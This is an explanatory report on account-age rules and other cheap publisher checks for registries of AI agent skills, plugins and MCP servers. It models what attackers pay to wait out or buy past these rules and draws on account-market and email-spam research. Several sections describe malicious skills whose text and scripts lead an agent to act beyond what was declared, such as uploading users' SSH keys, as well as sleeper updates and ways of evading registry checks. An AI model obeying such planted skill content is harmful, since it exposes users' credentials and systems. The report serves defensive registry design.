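# Account age and other cheap identity checks on who may publish code for AI agents

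## Publishing code for AI agents and the checks on publishers

Simple identity checks on software publishers are automatic tests that a public software catalogue runs on an account before accepting code from it. A typical check requires the publisher's account on GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers keep their code, to be at least, say, a week old. Such checks now decide who may publish code for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model acts for a user by running commands, reading files and calling services. People extend their agents with add-ons written by strangers, and in a catalogue an add-on that steals passwords looks much like one that formats spreadsheets. Catalogue operators rarely know the publishers, so they rely on facts about the account that a program can look up in a second.

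### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. The format's open standard, Agent Skills' *Specification*, requires only one file, SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. A subfolder may hold programs in languages such as Python or Bash. The AI company Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted the format and that community catalogues hold hundreds of thousands of skills.

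An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. For example, a database server might offer a query tool that an agent calls with a few parameters to get the matching rows. For *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) searched GitHub in June 2026 and found 148,919 distinct projects that matched MCP vocabulary. After they dropped the empty, inactive and toy projects, 33,319 remained.

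According to Anthropic's installation guide, a single plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can bundle skills, additional agents, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session).

An agent extension is any third-party skill, plugin or MCP server that a user adds to an agent. A registry is a public catalogue from which people or agents install extensions or software packages. The publisher is the account used to release an extension or package. In practice, whoever controls the account is the publisher, and someone else can take control without any visible sign.

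### What an installed skill can do

*Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that when a session starts, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill. If a description fits the user's request, the agent reads the full SKILL.md, then any further files it needs, and runs the scripts. A skill therefore acts through both its text and its scripts. The text enters the model's context, where nothing marks it as coming from an untrusted stranger. The scripts run as ordinary programs, and the model sees only their output. A script that formats a spreadsheet could also upload the user's SSH keys, which give access to remote servers, and still return the same spreadsheet as a harmless script.

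Li and colleagues describe the resulting problem with two sets. *A* contains every action open to the agent, including file operations, network calls and launching other programs. *D* contains the actions that the skill's author declares. A user who reads the description approves *D*, but the skill can direct the agent to do anything in *A*, because the standard does not require *D* to be complete or require the agent's software to restrict the skill to *D*. The header of SKILL.md may name the tools the skill uses, but the effect of that field varies. Claude Code applies it when authorising tools, while Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it.

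Installing a skill once also approves it for every later session. The approval is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a version of its contents, so an author who then rewrites the skill keeps the permission users gave it.

Some products make *A* smaller. The same skill runs in a sealed environment on Anthropic's hosted service but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, which has isolation modes that users must turn on. Kapner's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) lists what a newly installed plugin can reach: the terminal, local files and environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords for other services. MCP servers that run on the user's own machine carry a similar risk. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that arbitrary code execution, in which an outsider can run commands of their choosing, can easily arise around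 them.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier design that ran from 2023 to April 2024, avoided much of this. The provider's code stayed on the provider's servers, the model could make only a declared list of calls, and every plugin went through a review before it reached the store. Plugins were hard to write, and few people used them. Skills are easy to write, and the major community registries require no security review, so a user who wants safety has to judge the author. Anthropic advises installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing the rest. Kapner observes that most developers install plugins without reading any of the code.

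### From a publisher's account to a user's machine

ClawHub is the public registry for the agent program OpenClaw. To publish a skill there, such as one that tidies spreadsheets, an author needs a GitHub account and signs in to ClawHub from the command line. The registry can check the publisher at sign-in, before any code arrives. It can look at the account's age and activity, and it could also require a sponsor, a payment or proof of legal identity.

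The author then uploads the folder. ClawHub checks that the author's access token, a kind of password for programs, may publish for the chosen owner, and validates the name, version and files. A plugin's package name must begin with the owner's name, so an outsider cannot publish under the name of an organisation they do not control. The official MCP Registry has a similar rule. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a publisher who signs in through GitHub as "alice" must use a server name that starts with io.github.alice, and one who proves control of an internet domain uses that domain instead. These checks tie a name to an account or a domain, but anyone can register either. Li and colleagues found no marketplace that ties publication to a verified identity, so they assume an attacker can publish under any identity.

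When a publisher releases a new version, ClawHub holds it back from search and installation while automated security checks run on the files. It refuses the version if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time. OpenClaw's guide for authors, *Publishing*, also describes an option for plugins called trusted publishing. After a first ordinary release, the owner can name one GitHub repository and one build script as an approved source. Releases from that source then don't need a long-lived token that a thief could steal.

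OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* says that a public skill's page shows its owner, past versions, scan results, and counts of downloads, installs and stars. These counts are also evidence about the publisher, so publishers may be tempted to fake them. OpenClaw's rules forbid bulk publishing and manipulating metrics. Signed-in users can report a skill, and moderators can hide it or ban its publisher.

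A user, or the agent itself, installs the skill with one command. The command puts the files in a folder in the agent's workspace, and the agent loads them in its next session. Later versions arrive the same way, so the registry can check the skill again, but a dishonest publisher can also use an update to attack. How quickly a bad update reaches users depends on their settings. Claude Code automatically updates plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces but, by default, not from third-party ones.

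Users can also bypass registry checks on publishers. OpenClaw users can install a skill directly from a code repository or a local folder, according to OpenClaw's command reference, and Claude Code accepts any git repository as a plugin marketplace.

The checks that a registry can place along this path fall into six families:

- An age rule requires an account to have existed for a set time before it may publish.
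- Track record and popularity checks count what the account has done and how others have responded, in contributions, downloads or stars.
- Endorsement requires an established publisher to vouch for a newcomer.
- A verified name or legal identity ties the account to an internet domain, a company or a person's documents.
- Payment puts a fee or deposit between an account and the right to publish.
- Checks on the release itself examine the code, or the record of where and how someone built it, whoever the publisher is.

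Registries like age rules because they take almost no money or effort to run. GitHub shows the creation date of every account, the account's owner cannot edit it, and a registry can read it with one automatic request. Nobody has to review identity documents or settle disputes over scan results. Most programmers opened their accounts long before they wrote a skill, and newcomers wait a few days once. By May 2026, ClawHub required a GitHub account at least a week old, and OpenClaw's *ClawHub* says this rule "slows down abuse without blocking legitimate contributors". Fees and identity documents are harder on honest people, some of whom have no suitable card or prefer to publish under a pseudonym.

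### Four kinds of attacker

Whether a check works depends on who is trying to get past it. A bulk attacker opens new accounts and quickly publishes many malicious items, expecting to lose most of them. The ClawHavoc campaign of February 2026, in which Li and colleagues count at least 1,184 malicious skills, operated at this scale. Bulk attackers depend on free accounts that they can use immediately, so even a short wait disrupts them.

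A patient attacker may leave an account idle until it passes the checks, or publish a useful skill, collect users and change the skill later. An account or package that stays harmless until its owner uses it for an attack is called a sleeper.

A buyer pays for an account or project that already passes the checks, spending money instead of the time a patient attacker would spend. Sellers offer old accounts for this purpose. An aged account is one held or sold because its age passes checks.

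A hijacker takes over an honest publisher's account or publishing credentials, for instance by stealing an access token. The hijacker gains the account's age, reputation and verified name, along with its existing users, whose agents may fetch the next version without anyone approving it.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lists careless developers as a danger. They mean no harm, but bad code in their skills exposes users. An identity check does little against them, since they are who they appear to be.

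### Measuring a check

Any check on publishers can be treated as a detector that flags some accounts as suspect. Its recall is the share of attackers it catches. Its false-positive rate is the share of honest users it wrongly flags. Its precision is the share of its flags that are right, and this last figure depends heavily on the base rate, the share of attackers in the whole population. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

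precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Take an invented signal that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of honest users, and apply it to 100,000 publishers.

| Attackers among 100,000 publishers | Attackers flagged | Honest users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (base rate 10%) | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1,000 (base rate 1%) | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 100 (base rate 0.1%) | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

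The signal is equally good in all three rows, but in the last row a moderator reviewing the flags would find about 55 honest people for every attacker, because honest people far outnumber attackers.

Many studies summarise a signal's performance with the ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Most signals produce a score, such as the account's age in days, and someone has to choose the cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more attackers but also flags more honest users. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacker looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest user, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The invented signal above, which gives only a yes or no, has a high ROC AUC of 0.925 in every row of the table,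 because the measure does not depend on the base rate.

SkillScan, a real scanner that Liu and colleagues built to look for dangerous patterns in skills, shows the same effect. On 200 hand-labelled skills, it had a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%. It flagged 26.1% of 31,132 skills. If a similar share of the test skills, about a quarter, were vulnerable, its false-positive rate would be roughly 4%. A scanner with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of about 2% when looking for something present in one skill out of a thousand.

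The harm from wrongly flagging publishers depends on what happens to them. Under an age rule, an honest newcomer waits a week, so a registry can tolerate thousands of such errors. Wrongful bans are harder to tolerate. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub computes abuse signals about publishers every day, but publishers who cross the ban threshold first get a warning and a deadline, and weaker signals never trigger automatic action.

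Another weakness of recall, not visible in the table, is that it depends on which attackers were tested and when. An age rule tested on last year's bulk attackers may catch 90% of them. Once attackers learn that the limit is seven days, those who wait eight days before publishing get through, and recall falls even though the rule is the same. The false-positive rate stays almost the same, since honest users have no reason to change what they do.

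## What it costs to wait out an age rule or buy an old account

How much an age rule hampers attackers depends on what it costs them to wait or to buy an old account. We can roughly estimate the cost of waiting with simple arithmetic, and researchers who track account sales have recorded prices.

### A stock of ageing accounts

Suppose an attacker wants to keep 12 malicious publisher accounts active on a registry, and moderators ban each one three days after its first attack. The attacker then needs four replacements a day. Without an age rule, the attacker can open them on the day they are needed. Under a seven-day rule, the attacker still opens four accounts a day but must wait a week to use them, so 28 accounts are always sitting idle.

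In general, let *k* be the number of accounts the attacker keeps active, *L* the number of days each survives after its first attack, and *W* the number of days the rule requires. The attacker needs *k*/*L* replacements a day, and each one waits *W* days before use, so

accounts ageing at any time = *kW*/*L*.

Here are the results for *k* = 12 and *L* = 3. The last column adds an assumption that the platform finds and removes 1% of the ageing accounts every day.

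| Required age (*W*) | Accounts ageing, no removals | New accounts a day, no removals | New accounts a day, 1% removed daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 28 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 14 days | 56 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 365 days | 1,460 | 4 | 157 |

If nobody removes ageing accounts, a longer wait means the attacker has to hold more of them at once, but still creates only four new ones a day. The wait mainly delays the first attack. If a registry raises its limit from seven days to 14, the attacks stop for a week and then resume at the old rate. They don't stop at all if the attacker already holds older accounts.

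If opening an account costs *c* and keeping it costs *h* a day, the attacker spends (*k*/*L*)(*c* + *hW*) a day. For a free account that nobody logs in to, *h* is close to zero, because the account is just a username, a password and an email address in a file. Waiting a year would then add 365*h* to the cost of each account, which is very little.

The wait does make attackers slower to act. An attacker who wants to go from 12 active accounts to 24 has to start registering more accounts *W* days ahead, and people who act on impulse have no aged accounts ready.

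Removals change the result because they compound over the wait. If a share *s* of accounts survives until it is old enough, the attacker must open *k*/(*Ls*) a day. At a removal rate of 1% a day, about 93% of accounts survive a week but only 2.6% survive a year. An attacker facing a one-year rule would need about 157 new accounts a day and a stock of roughly 15,000 waiting accounts. A long age rule can be expensive to get past if somebody is looking for the waiting accounts.

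Only GitHub could notice accounts that are being left to age for later use on ClawHub. ClawHub checks an account's age when its owner signs in, so it has no record of accounts that have never signed in. A registry could instead count age from the date someone signs up with it, which would give it a record of the ageing accounts. But then a programmer with a ten-year-old GitHub account would have to wait like everyone else.

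### What each account has to earn

Waiting or buying is worthwhile if each malicious item brings in more than its share of the account's cost. If an account costs *p*, its owner publishes *n* items before the ban, and each item earns *g* on average, the attacker profits when

*p*/*n* < *g*.

The cost per skill depends on how many skills each account publishes as well as on the account's price. If the 1,184 known skills of the ClawHavoc campaign were spread evenly over the 12 accounts in the example, each account would publish about 99. An account bought for $20 would then add about 20 cents to the cost of each skill. If the registry let a new publisher release only one skill until someone had reviewed it, the account would add the full $20 to the cost of that skill. A cap like this could raise the cost per skill by a factor of about 99 without making anyone wait longer.

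Faster bans raise both the attacker's cost per item and the number of replacement accounts the attacker needs. An account that publishes *m* items a day for *L* days before it is banned yields *mL* items, so halving *L* doubles both.

The gain per item is harder to estimate. Most installations may yield nothing, but one stolen cryptocurrency wallet could pay for hundreds of accounts. An attacker targeting one company may accept a cost per item that would make a bulk attack unprofitable.

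### Why free names make newcomers pay

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens to cooperation when people can drop a bad name and come back under a new one for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1, and two cheats get nothing. After each round, newcomers replace a share *α* of the players. Everyone can look up what a name has done, but not who is behind it.

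If players in a repeated game have permanent names, everyone can cooperate all the time, because players can punish a cheat in the next round. A cheat who can get a new name for free escapes punishment by returning as a newcomer. In theory, the players could still keep everyone honest by agreeing that a single act of cheating ends all cooperation for good. In practice, one malicious player, or one person who hits the wrong key, would then end cooperation for everybody.

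A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. Newcomers cooperate with veterans, and veterans cheat them with some probability *q*. To deter cheating, *q* has to be large enough that starting over hurts more than cheating pays. A veteran who cheats a cooperator gains 1 extra point. If still in the game next round, which has probability 1 − *α*, the cheat is now a newcomer and loses in two ways:

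- The cheat meets a veteran with probability 1 − *α*, and loses 2 points if that veteran cheats.
- The cheat gives up the extra point that veterans earn by cheating newcomers, whom they meet with probability *α*.

In a large population that makes few mistakes, the expected loss is *q*(1 − *α*)(2 − *α*), where *q* is how often veterans cheat newcomers and *α* is the share of players who leave each round. This loss must be at least 1, so if a tenth of the players leave each round, veterans have to cheat newcomers at least about 58% of the time.

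These dues also fall on honest newcomers, so the group's average payoff is lower than it would be with permanent names. It is 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*) of the maximum, or about 95% when *α* is a tenth. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better once mistakes or malicious players are possible. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore a drawback of letting people change names freely.

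An age rule also imposes dues, in the form of a waiting period, but it differs from the model in ways that favour attackers. Dues deter cheating only if the newcomer loses at least as much as cheating would gain, and an attacker loses almost nothing by leaving an account alone for a week. In the model, part of the newcomer's loss goes to the veterans, which reduces waste, but nobody gains from a new publisher's week of waiting. Friedman and Resnick call slow registration procedures wasteful for this reason. An attacker can also hold a thousand accounts at once, while players in the model use one name at a time.

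John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, examined attacks in which one person poses as many in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave them their name. One defence is to make every identity prove that it has some scarce resource, such as computing power. Douceur showed that this limits an attacker only if all the identities have to prove it at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can use the same resource for one identity after another. Age is an even weaker test, because the attacker supplies no resource and 1,460 accounts age as fast as one.

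Friedman and Resnick considered two other ways to stop people from starting over. An entry fee wastes nothing, because the money goes to somebody else, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may shut out poor honest users. Their own proposal was a certificate that each person can get only once for a given community. A trusted intermediary checks that the applicant hasn't had one before, then uses a cryptographic method called a blind signature to sign the applicant's new name without seeing it. The person stays anonymous but can't start over with a clean record. For registries, this would work against bulk attackers, who need many names, but not against a patient attacker who needs only one.

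If a registry publishes its age limit, attackers can also do just enough to pass it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a designer announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who can then change their own features to pass it. Each person changes only if acceptance is worth more to them than the money, time or effort the change takes, and makes the easiest change that is enough. Under a seven-day rule, an attacker's easiest change is to wait seven days, so a registry should expect a cluster of malicious accounts that are eight or nine days old. If the registry then moves the limit to 14 days, the cluster will probably move to 15.

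Some attackers have a reason to wait longer than the age rule requires. Platforms often treat old accounts less strictly than new ones, so an older account may survive longer after its first attack. That would make *L* larger and reduce the number of replacement accounts the attacker needs.

All of this assumes that an account stays with the person who opened it. In 1999 the economist Steven Tadelis modelled a market in which owners sell their names and the public can't see the sale. According to Friedman and Resnick's summary, good performers may sell their names to worse ones, so people learn less from a good name than they otherwise would, though they still learn something. In a later Tadelis model, being able to sell a good name on leaving gives the owner a reason to behave well until the end. In a registry, though, a sale that rewards an honest publisher for years of good conduct can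 also give an attacker the account.

### Prices of new and old accounts

The most careful price study is old, but it is the only one here in which researchers bought accounts in bulk and checked them. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. Prices ranged from 1 to 20 cents an account, with a median of 4 cents. Sellers filled 70% of the orders within a day.

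These sellers were already registering accounts ahead of demand, as the stock formula describes, and the median account was 31 days old when it was sold. Some advertised the age, because Twitter required stronger evidence of misbehaviour to disable an older account than a new one. One seller charged 4 cents each for accounts with a median age of 323 days, while two others charged between 1 and 3 cents for accounts less than a day old.

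So ten and a half months of age added between 1 and 3 cents to the price, if the difference came from age and not from other differences between the sellers. Keeping an account therefore cost at most about 0.01 cents a day. At that rate, the 1,460 accounts that a one-year rule would require in the example would cost about 14 cents a day to hold. For the cost of holding an account to cancel out a gain of $20, the rule would have to require a wait of more than 500 years.

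Other checks raised the price more than account age did. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost 4.7 cents on average, against 3.0 cents without one. Sellers in the same trade asked 10 cents for an ordinary Facebook account and between 45 cents and $1.50 for one tied to a phone number. Thomas and colleagues had permission only from Twitter, so they could not test the Facebook accounts, and some of those offers may have been scams.

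Recent figures are sellers' advertised prices, which may differ from what buyers pay. For its *SecuritySnack* (2026), the security company DomainTools surveyed websites that sell accounts and found one with separate prices for new and old accounts on X (formerly Twitter).

| Accounts | New | Old | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2012–13, different sellers, price each | $0.01–0.03 | $0.04 | 1.3 to 4 |
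| X, 2026, one shop, single account | $9 | $20 | 2.2 |
| X, 2026, same shop, price each in a set of five | $8 | $19 | 2.4 |

DomainTools did not buy any of these accounts and does not give the age of the old ones. If the single-account prices are accurate, an attacker who needs four accounts a day would pay $80 a day for old ones instead of $36 for new ones. An organised attacker may have to pay far less than this extra $44 a day, because someone who buys new accounts and keeps them for a year avoids most of the extra $11 per account.

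The shop charges about double for old accounts, even though waiting seems to cost little. Some accounts probably die in storage. If that explained the whole difference, about 45% would survive to be sold as old, since $9 divided by 0.45 is $20. The old accounts may also come with followers and past posts, or may be stolen. The shop could also be charging impatient customers extra for convenience. The advertised prices aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

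The cost of making a new account is easier to track than the price of an old one. Most large platforms text a code to a phone number before opening an account, and an industry sells the use of numbers to receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which records the daily price of one verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price over the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia.

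The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. A check that depends on something people must buy or prove can therefore cost about 60 times as much in one country as in another. Local prices and identification rules can't make an age rule harder to meet, because the wait is the same everywhere. The index's listed price is not always the price of a working account. When the team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's worked over 90% of the time.

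Accounts that come with an audience cost much more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Acharya and colleagues, 2024) covers 38,253 listings collected from 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157 overall, and medians by platform ranged from $14 for Facebook and $17 for X to $755 for TikTok and $759 for YouTube. Of the accounts whose profiles the researchers could inspect, more than 70% were less than about three and a half years old. Buyers in this market seem to pay mostly for followers. A seven-day or even a one-year rule would still let most of these accounts through.

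Asking prices are also well above what people pay. In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) studied one of the largest of these marketplaces and found that the average listing price was $5,400, while the average sale price was $731 among sales with public amounts. They suspect that cheaper accounts are more likely to sell in public, so the real gap may be smaller.

None of these studies gives a price for a GitHub account old enough to get an attacker past ClawHub's rule, but there is clearly a trade in GitHub accounts. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) cites earlier researchers who obtained 1,023 accounts from the black market for stars, which make a project look popular, and used them to identify 63,872 more suspected accounts from 2015 to 2019. Criminals also trade software-signing certificates and accounts that carry a verified developer name.

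*Stargazers Ghost Network* (Terefos, 2024) gives indirect evidence of the price of an account. Terefos, who works at the security company Check Point, traced more than 3,000 GitHub accounts that one group used to spread malware for paying customers. Some of the accounts were stolen, and Terefos notes that criminals buy and sell stolen GitHub passwords. The group had earned an estimated $100,000 in all, or about $33 an account. If the estimate is right, the group could not have paid more than that on average and still made money. Its customers may have earned far more from the malware, so other attackers might pay more for an account.

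The group also protected its most useful accounts by dividing the work. One account owned the page that victims saw, another edited its download link, a third hosted the malware, and others added stars. GitHub usually banned only the account that hosted the malware, and the group then pointed the link at a new host. On one page, the group changed the link six times between 28 May and 10 June 2024.

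In the model's terms, the group kept the visible account in use for a long time by letting cheap, new accounts get banned instead. A skill publisher could do the same, since a skill can include instructions for an agent to fetch a file from somewhere else. One old account might then last for months, so the attacker would hardly need a stock of them.

### Signs that an account has changed hands

If registries could detect a sale, they could treat the account as new and restart its waiting period. Buyers often reveal a sale by changing the owner's details on the account. YouTube gives each channel a permanent identifier, so Cuevas and colleagues could follow 4,641 channels after their owners put them up for sale, even if the channels were renamed. Over five months, 1,024 of them took on a new identity. The new owners typically changed the handle, title and description within about 36 hours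 of one another, and the median change came about a month after the listing.

The researchers looked for the same pattern across YouTube. They checked about 1.35 million channels in early 2025 and again in March, and found that 10,200 had a new handle. A language model compared the old and new profiles and classified 3,584 of these channels as having a new identity. On a sample of 1,020 that the researchers labelled by hand, the model had a false-positive rate of 4.9% and missed 3.8% of the real cases.

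At those rates, roughly nine flags in ten should be right among channels that changed their handle, because about a third of those channels really had been repurposed. The same rates would be poor for a search of all 1.35 million channels, where new identities are much rarer. GitHub accounts also keep a permanent number when their owners change the username, so a registry that stored the number could run a similar check with very little effort.

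A change in writing style is a weaker clue that an account has a new owner. In *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (2020), this clue alone identified 57% of the repurposed accounts in one set and 35.5% in another. Username changes worked better, especially when the researchers also compared the old and new names and descriptions.

All of these methods look for a new identity, but a buyer who wants to publish a malicious skill has good reason to keep the old one, because the account's name and history are what the buyer paid for. The marketplace study would have missed buyers who left the channel as it was, so it doesn't show how many did. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, argues that bought accounts carry "detectable artifacts" but does not measure any. Katyal also concedes that account age does not protect against sleepers, and that for stolen accounts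 the useful clue is a break in behaviour.

DomainTools lists breaks of this kind, such as an account that suddenly becomes very busy after months idle, or an owner who logs in from a new country on a new device and immediately changes the recovery email address. The company gives no error rates. The first pattern also fits an honest programmer who opened a GitHub account as a student and publishes a first skill years later, so a registry that acted on it alone would probably flag many such people. The login pattern is stronger evidence, but the registry doesn't have GitHub's login data.

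Catching accounts at registration gave the best results. Thomas and colleagues used the accounts they had bought to learn how each seller's software behaved. It built usernames from a formula, skipped steps that real people take after signing up, and filled in the form at recognizable speeds. These patterns matched several million accounts in a year of Twitter registrations and 95% of the accounts the researchers had bought. Twitter then suspended the accounts in bulk. Judging by appeals from suspended users, fewer than one in 10,000 suspensions was a mistake, although that method misses honest owners who never appealed.

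Ordinary moderation had been much less effective against accounts being held for sale. Twitter had suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed dormant. The figure was 57% for small sellers on freelance websites, who took little care to make their accounts look unrelated, and 5% for sellers with their own web shops. In the example with 12 active accounts, losing 5% during the wait would mean opening 4.2 accounts a day instead of four, and losing 57% would mean opening 9.3.

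Right after the mass suspension, the researchers placed new orders with the ten sellers they thought had the largest stocks, and 90% of the 14,067 accounts they received were already suspended. Two weeks later, the share suspended on arrival had fallen to 54% because the sellers had made new accounts. Twitter had no age rule to stop customers from using those accounts immediately. Under a one-year rule, the sellers would have had to wait a year to rebuild their stock or find old accounts that the purge had missed. The purge depended on Twitter's private sign-up records, and GitHub holds the equivalent records for an age rule based on GitHub accounts.

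## Domain and sender age against email spam

Mail filters have distrusted new senders for more than twenty years, so email shows how well an age check works after attackers have had time to adapt. Like attackers on a skill registry, spammers can wait for a domain or account to age, or buy or steal an old one.

When a stranger sends a message, the mail server has little information beyond the connecting machine's IP address, the sender's and recipient's email addresses and, once it accepts the text, any links inside. The email addresses and links contain domain names such as example.com, which anyone can rent from companies called registrars, usually for one to ten years at a time. Spammers need domains for the sites they advertise and often also for their mail servers. The talk *Spam, Domain Names and Registrars* cites a rule at AOL, then a large mail provider, to refuse connections from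 machines that had no name.

### Blocking new domains

The simplest age check looks up the creation date of each domain in a message, or compares the domain with a daily list of new names, and rejects the message if the domain is too young. The security company Palo Alto Networks recommends a limit of 32 days for web traffic and restarts the count when a domain changes owner. Mail filters can use a similar list of new domains. A spammer can get past a 32-day limit by registering a domain and waiting 33 days to use it.

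Hao, Thomas and colleagues (2013) measured how old spammers' domains were in *Understanding the Domain Registration Behavior of Spammers*. They recorded changes to the list of .com names every five minutes from March to July 2012 and found 12,824,401 new domains. They counted a domain as a spammer's if it later appeared on one of two blocklists or in their spam trap, a mail server with no real users that receives only spam. By this test, 134,455 of the new domains, about 1%, belonged to spammers.

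To see how old domains were when spammers used them, the researchers also looked at every .com domain that appeared in the trap or on one of the blocklists in those months. Between 35 and 40% were less than 30 days old, so a 30-day limit would have caught a little over a third of them. Between 40 and 50% were less than 60 days old. The real shares were probably somewhat higher, because the trap also picked up links to legitimate old sites such as google.com and blocklisting lagged behind the spam.

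Since 99% of new domains never turned up in spam, a rule that blocks all new domains has a precision of about 1%, counted by domain. This is probably acceptable for email filters because few people expect important mail from a three-week-old domain, and its owner only has to wait for the domain to age.

Spammers used up domains quickly. More than 60% of the .com domains in the trap each appeared on only one day. In the previous section's cost model, a spammer who uses one domain a day under a 30-day rule needs 30 domains in waiting. Unlike a GitHub account, which is free, each domain cost about $8 to $12 to register. That fee covers at least a year, so a 30-day wait adds nothing to it, and only a minimum age of more than a year would make the spammer pay twice.

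Hao and colleagues then looked for clues other than age. Spammers often bought in bulk: half of their domains came in groups of ten or more from the same registrar within the same five minutes. To decide when a group was abnormally large, the researchers modelled ordinary sales. Customers arrive at random, and each buys a random number of domains. If both numbers follow Poisson distributions, with means *λ*<sub>N</sub> for customers and *λ*<sub>X</sub> for domains per customer, then the number *Y* sold in five minutes satisfies

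*λ*<sub>X</sub> = Var(*Y*)/E(*Y*) − 1 and *λ*<sub>N</sub> = E(*Y*)/*λ*<sub>X</sub>.

The average and variance of a registrar's sales are therefore enough to fit the model. The researchers fitted a separate model for each registrar and hour of the day, leaving out the largest groups where that improved the fit. They called a group a spike if the model gave it a probability of one in 10,000 or less. Spikes contained 42% of the spammers' domains and 15% of all domains. A filter that blocked every domain in a spike would still be right only about 3% of the time.

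A later detector, *PREDATOR* (2016), did much better by examining how each domain was registered. On five months of .com and .net registrations, it detected 70% of the malicious domains with a false-positive rate of 0.35%, typically days or weeks before blocklists did. If 1% of new domains were malicious, as in the 2012 data, about two-thirds of the flagged domains would be malicious. All domains are the same age at registration, so this result comes entirely from other clues. According to Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm*, the method assumes that malicious buyers register domains differently from honest ones. Twitter's purge of accounts made for sale worked on the same principle.

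### Making unknown senders wait

Filters also keep records on the machines that send mail. Mail from a machine that has sent wanted mail for years gets through easily. A machine with no history gets little trust, and a large provider may accept only a little of its mail at first. A company that moves to a new mail server therefore starts with a few messages a day and raises the volume over several weeks, which mail administrators call warming up. If few recipients report the messages as spam, the provider accepts more.

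A spammer can warm up an address too, by sending harmless mail to accounts under the spammer's control. This takes more work than leaving an account idle, because the spammer has to build a record for the address during the wait. A spammer can also send a little mail from each of thousands of infected home computers, so that no single machine sends enough to stand out.

Greylisting is a cruder test of unknown senders, and researchers have measured it more thoroughly. Kucherawy and Crocker (2012), in *Email Greylisting*, an internet standard, define it as "providing temporarily degraded service to unknown email clients". It usually works like this:

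1. A machine connects and offers a message. The server notes the machine's IP address, the sender's address and the recipient's address.
2. If the server hasn't seen this combination before, it refuses the message with an error that means "try again later".
3. Ordinary mail software keeps the message and tries again. Much spam software moves on to the next victim.
4. Once a set time has passed, often five minutes, the server accepts a new attempt and remembers the combination for the future.

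The server never checks the content. A spammer can get through by retrying from the same IP address after the delay, which requires only a small change to the spammer's software.

Early results for greylisting were good. Slides from 2005 on the website of OpenBSD, an operating-system project, report that it usually cut mail sessions by 50 to 65% at sites including the University of Alberta. In a conference paper the same year, John Levine, an author and consultant who runs his own mail system, concluded that cautious greylisting worked well. He revisited the question in *Greylisting still works* (2011) because some people argued that spammers had adapted. About two thirds of the new addresses in his logs never made a successful retry.

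Supporters had also hoped that the delay would give blocklists time to list spammers. Levine found that this hardly ever happened, because the few addresses that reached a blocklist did so only after hours or days, far longer than anyone would hold up ordinary mail. A delay can help in this way only if it lasts longer than detection takes, and the same is true of release delays on software.

Pagani, De Astis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*, tested 11 samples of spam software from four malware families. Together, these families sent 93% of the spam from botnets (networks of infected computers) in 2014, or about 70% of all spam. The researchers ran each sample in a sealed environment and directed its mail to their own server. They also tested nolisting, in which a domain lists a dead mail server first and a working one second. Proper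 mail software tries the second when the first fails.

| Malware family | Share of botnet spam, 2014 | Greylisting stopped it | Nolisting stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutwail | 46.9% | yes | no |
| Kelihos | 36.3% | no | yes |
| Darkmailer (two versions) | 9.8% | yes | no |

More than a decade after greylisting was introduced in 2003, it stopped the botnet families that sent 57% of botnet spam, or about 43% of all spam. None of the families got past both techniques.

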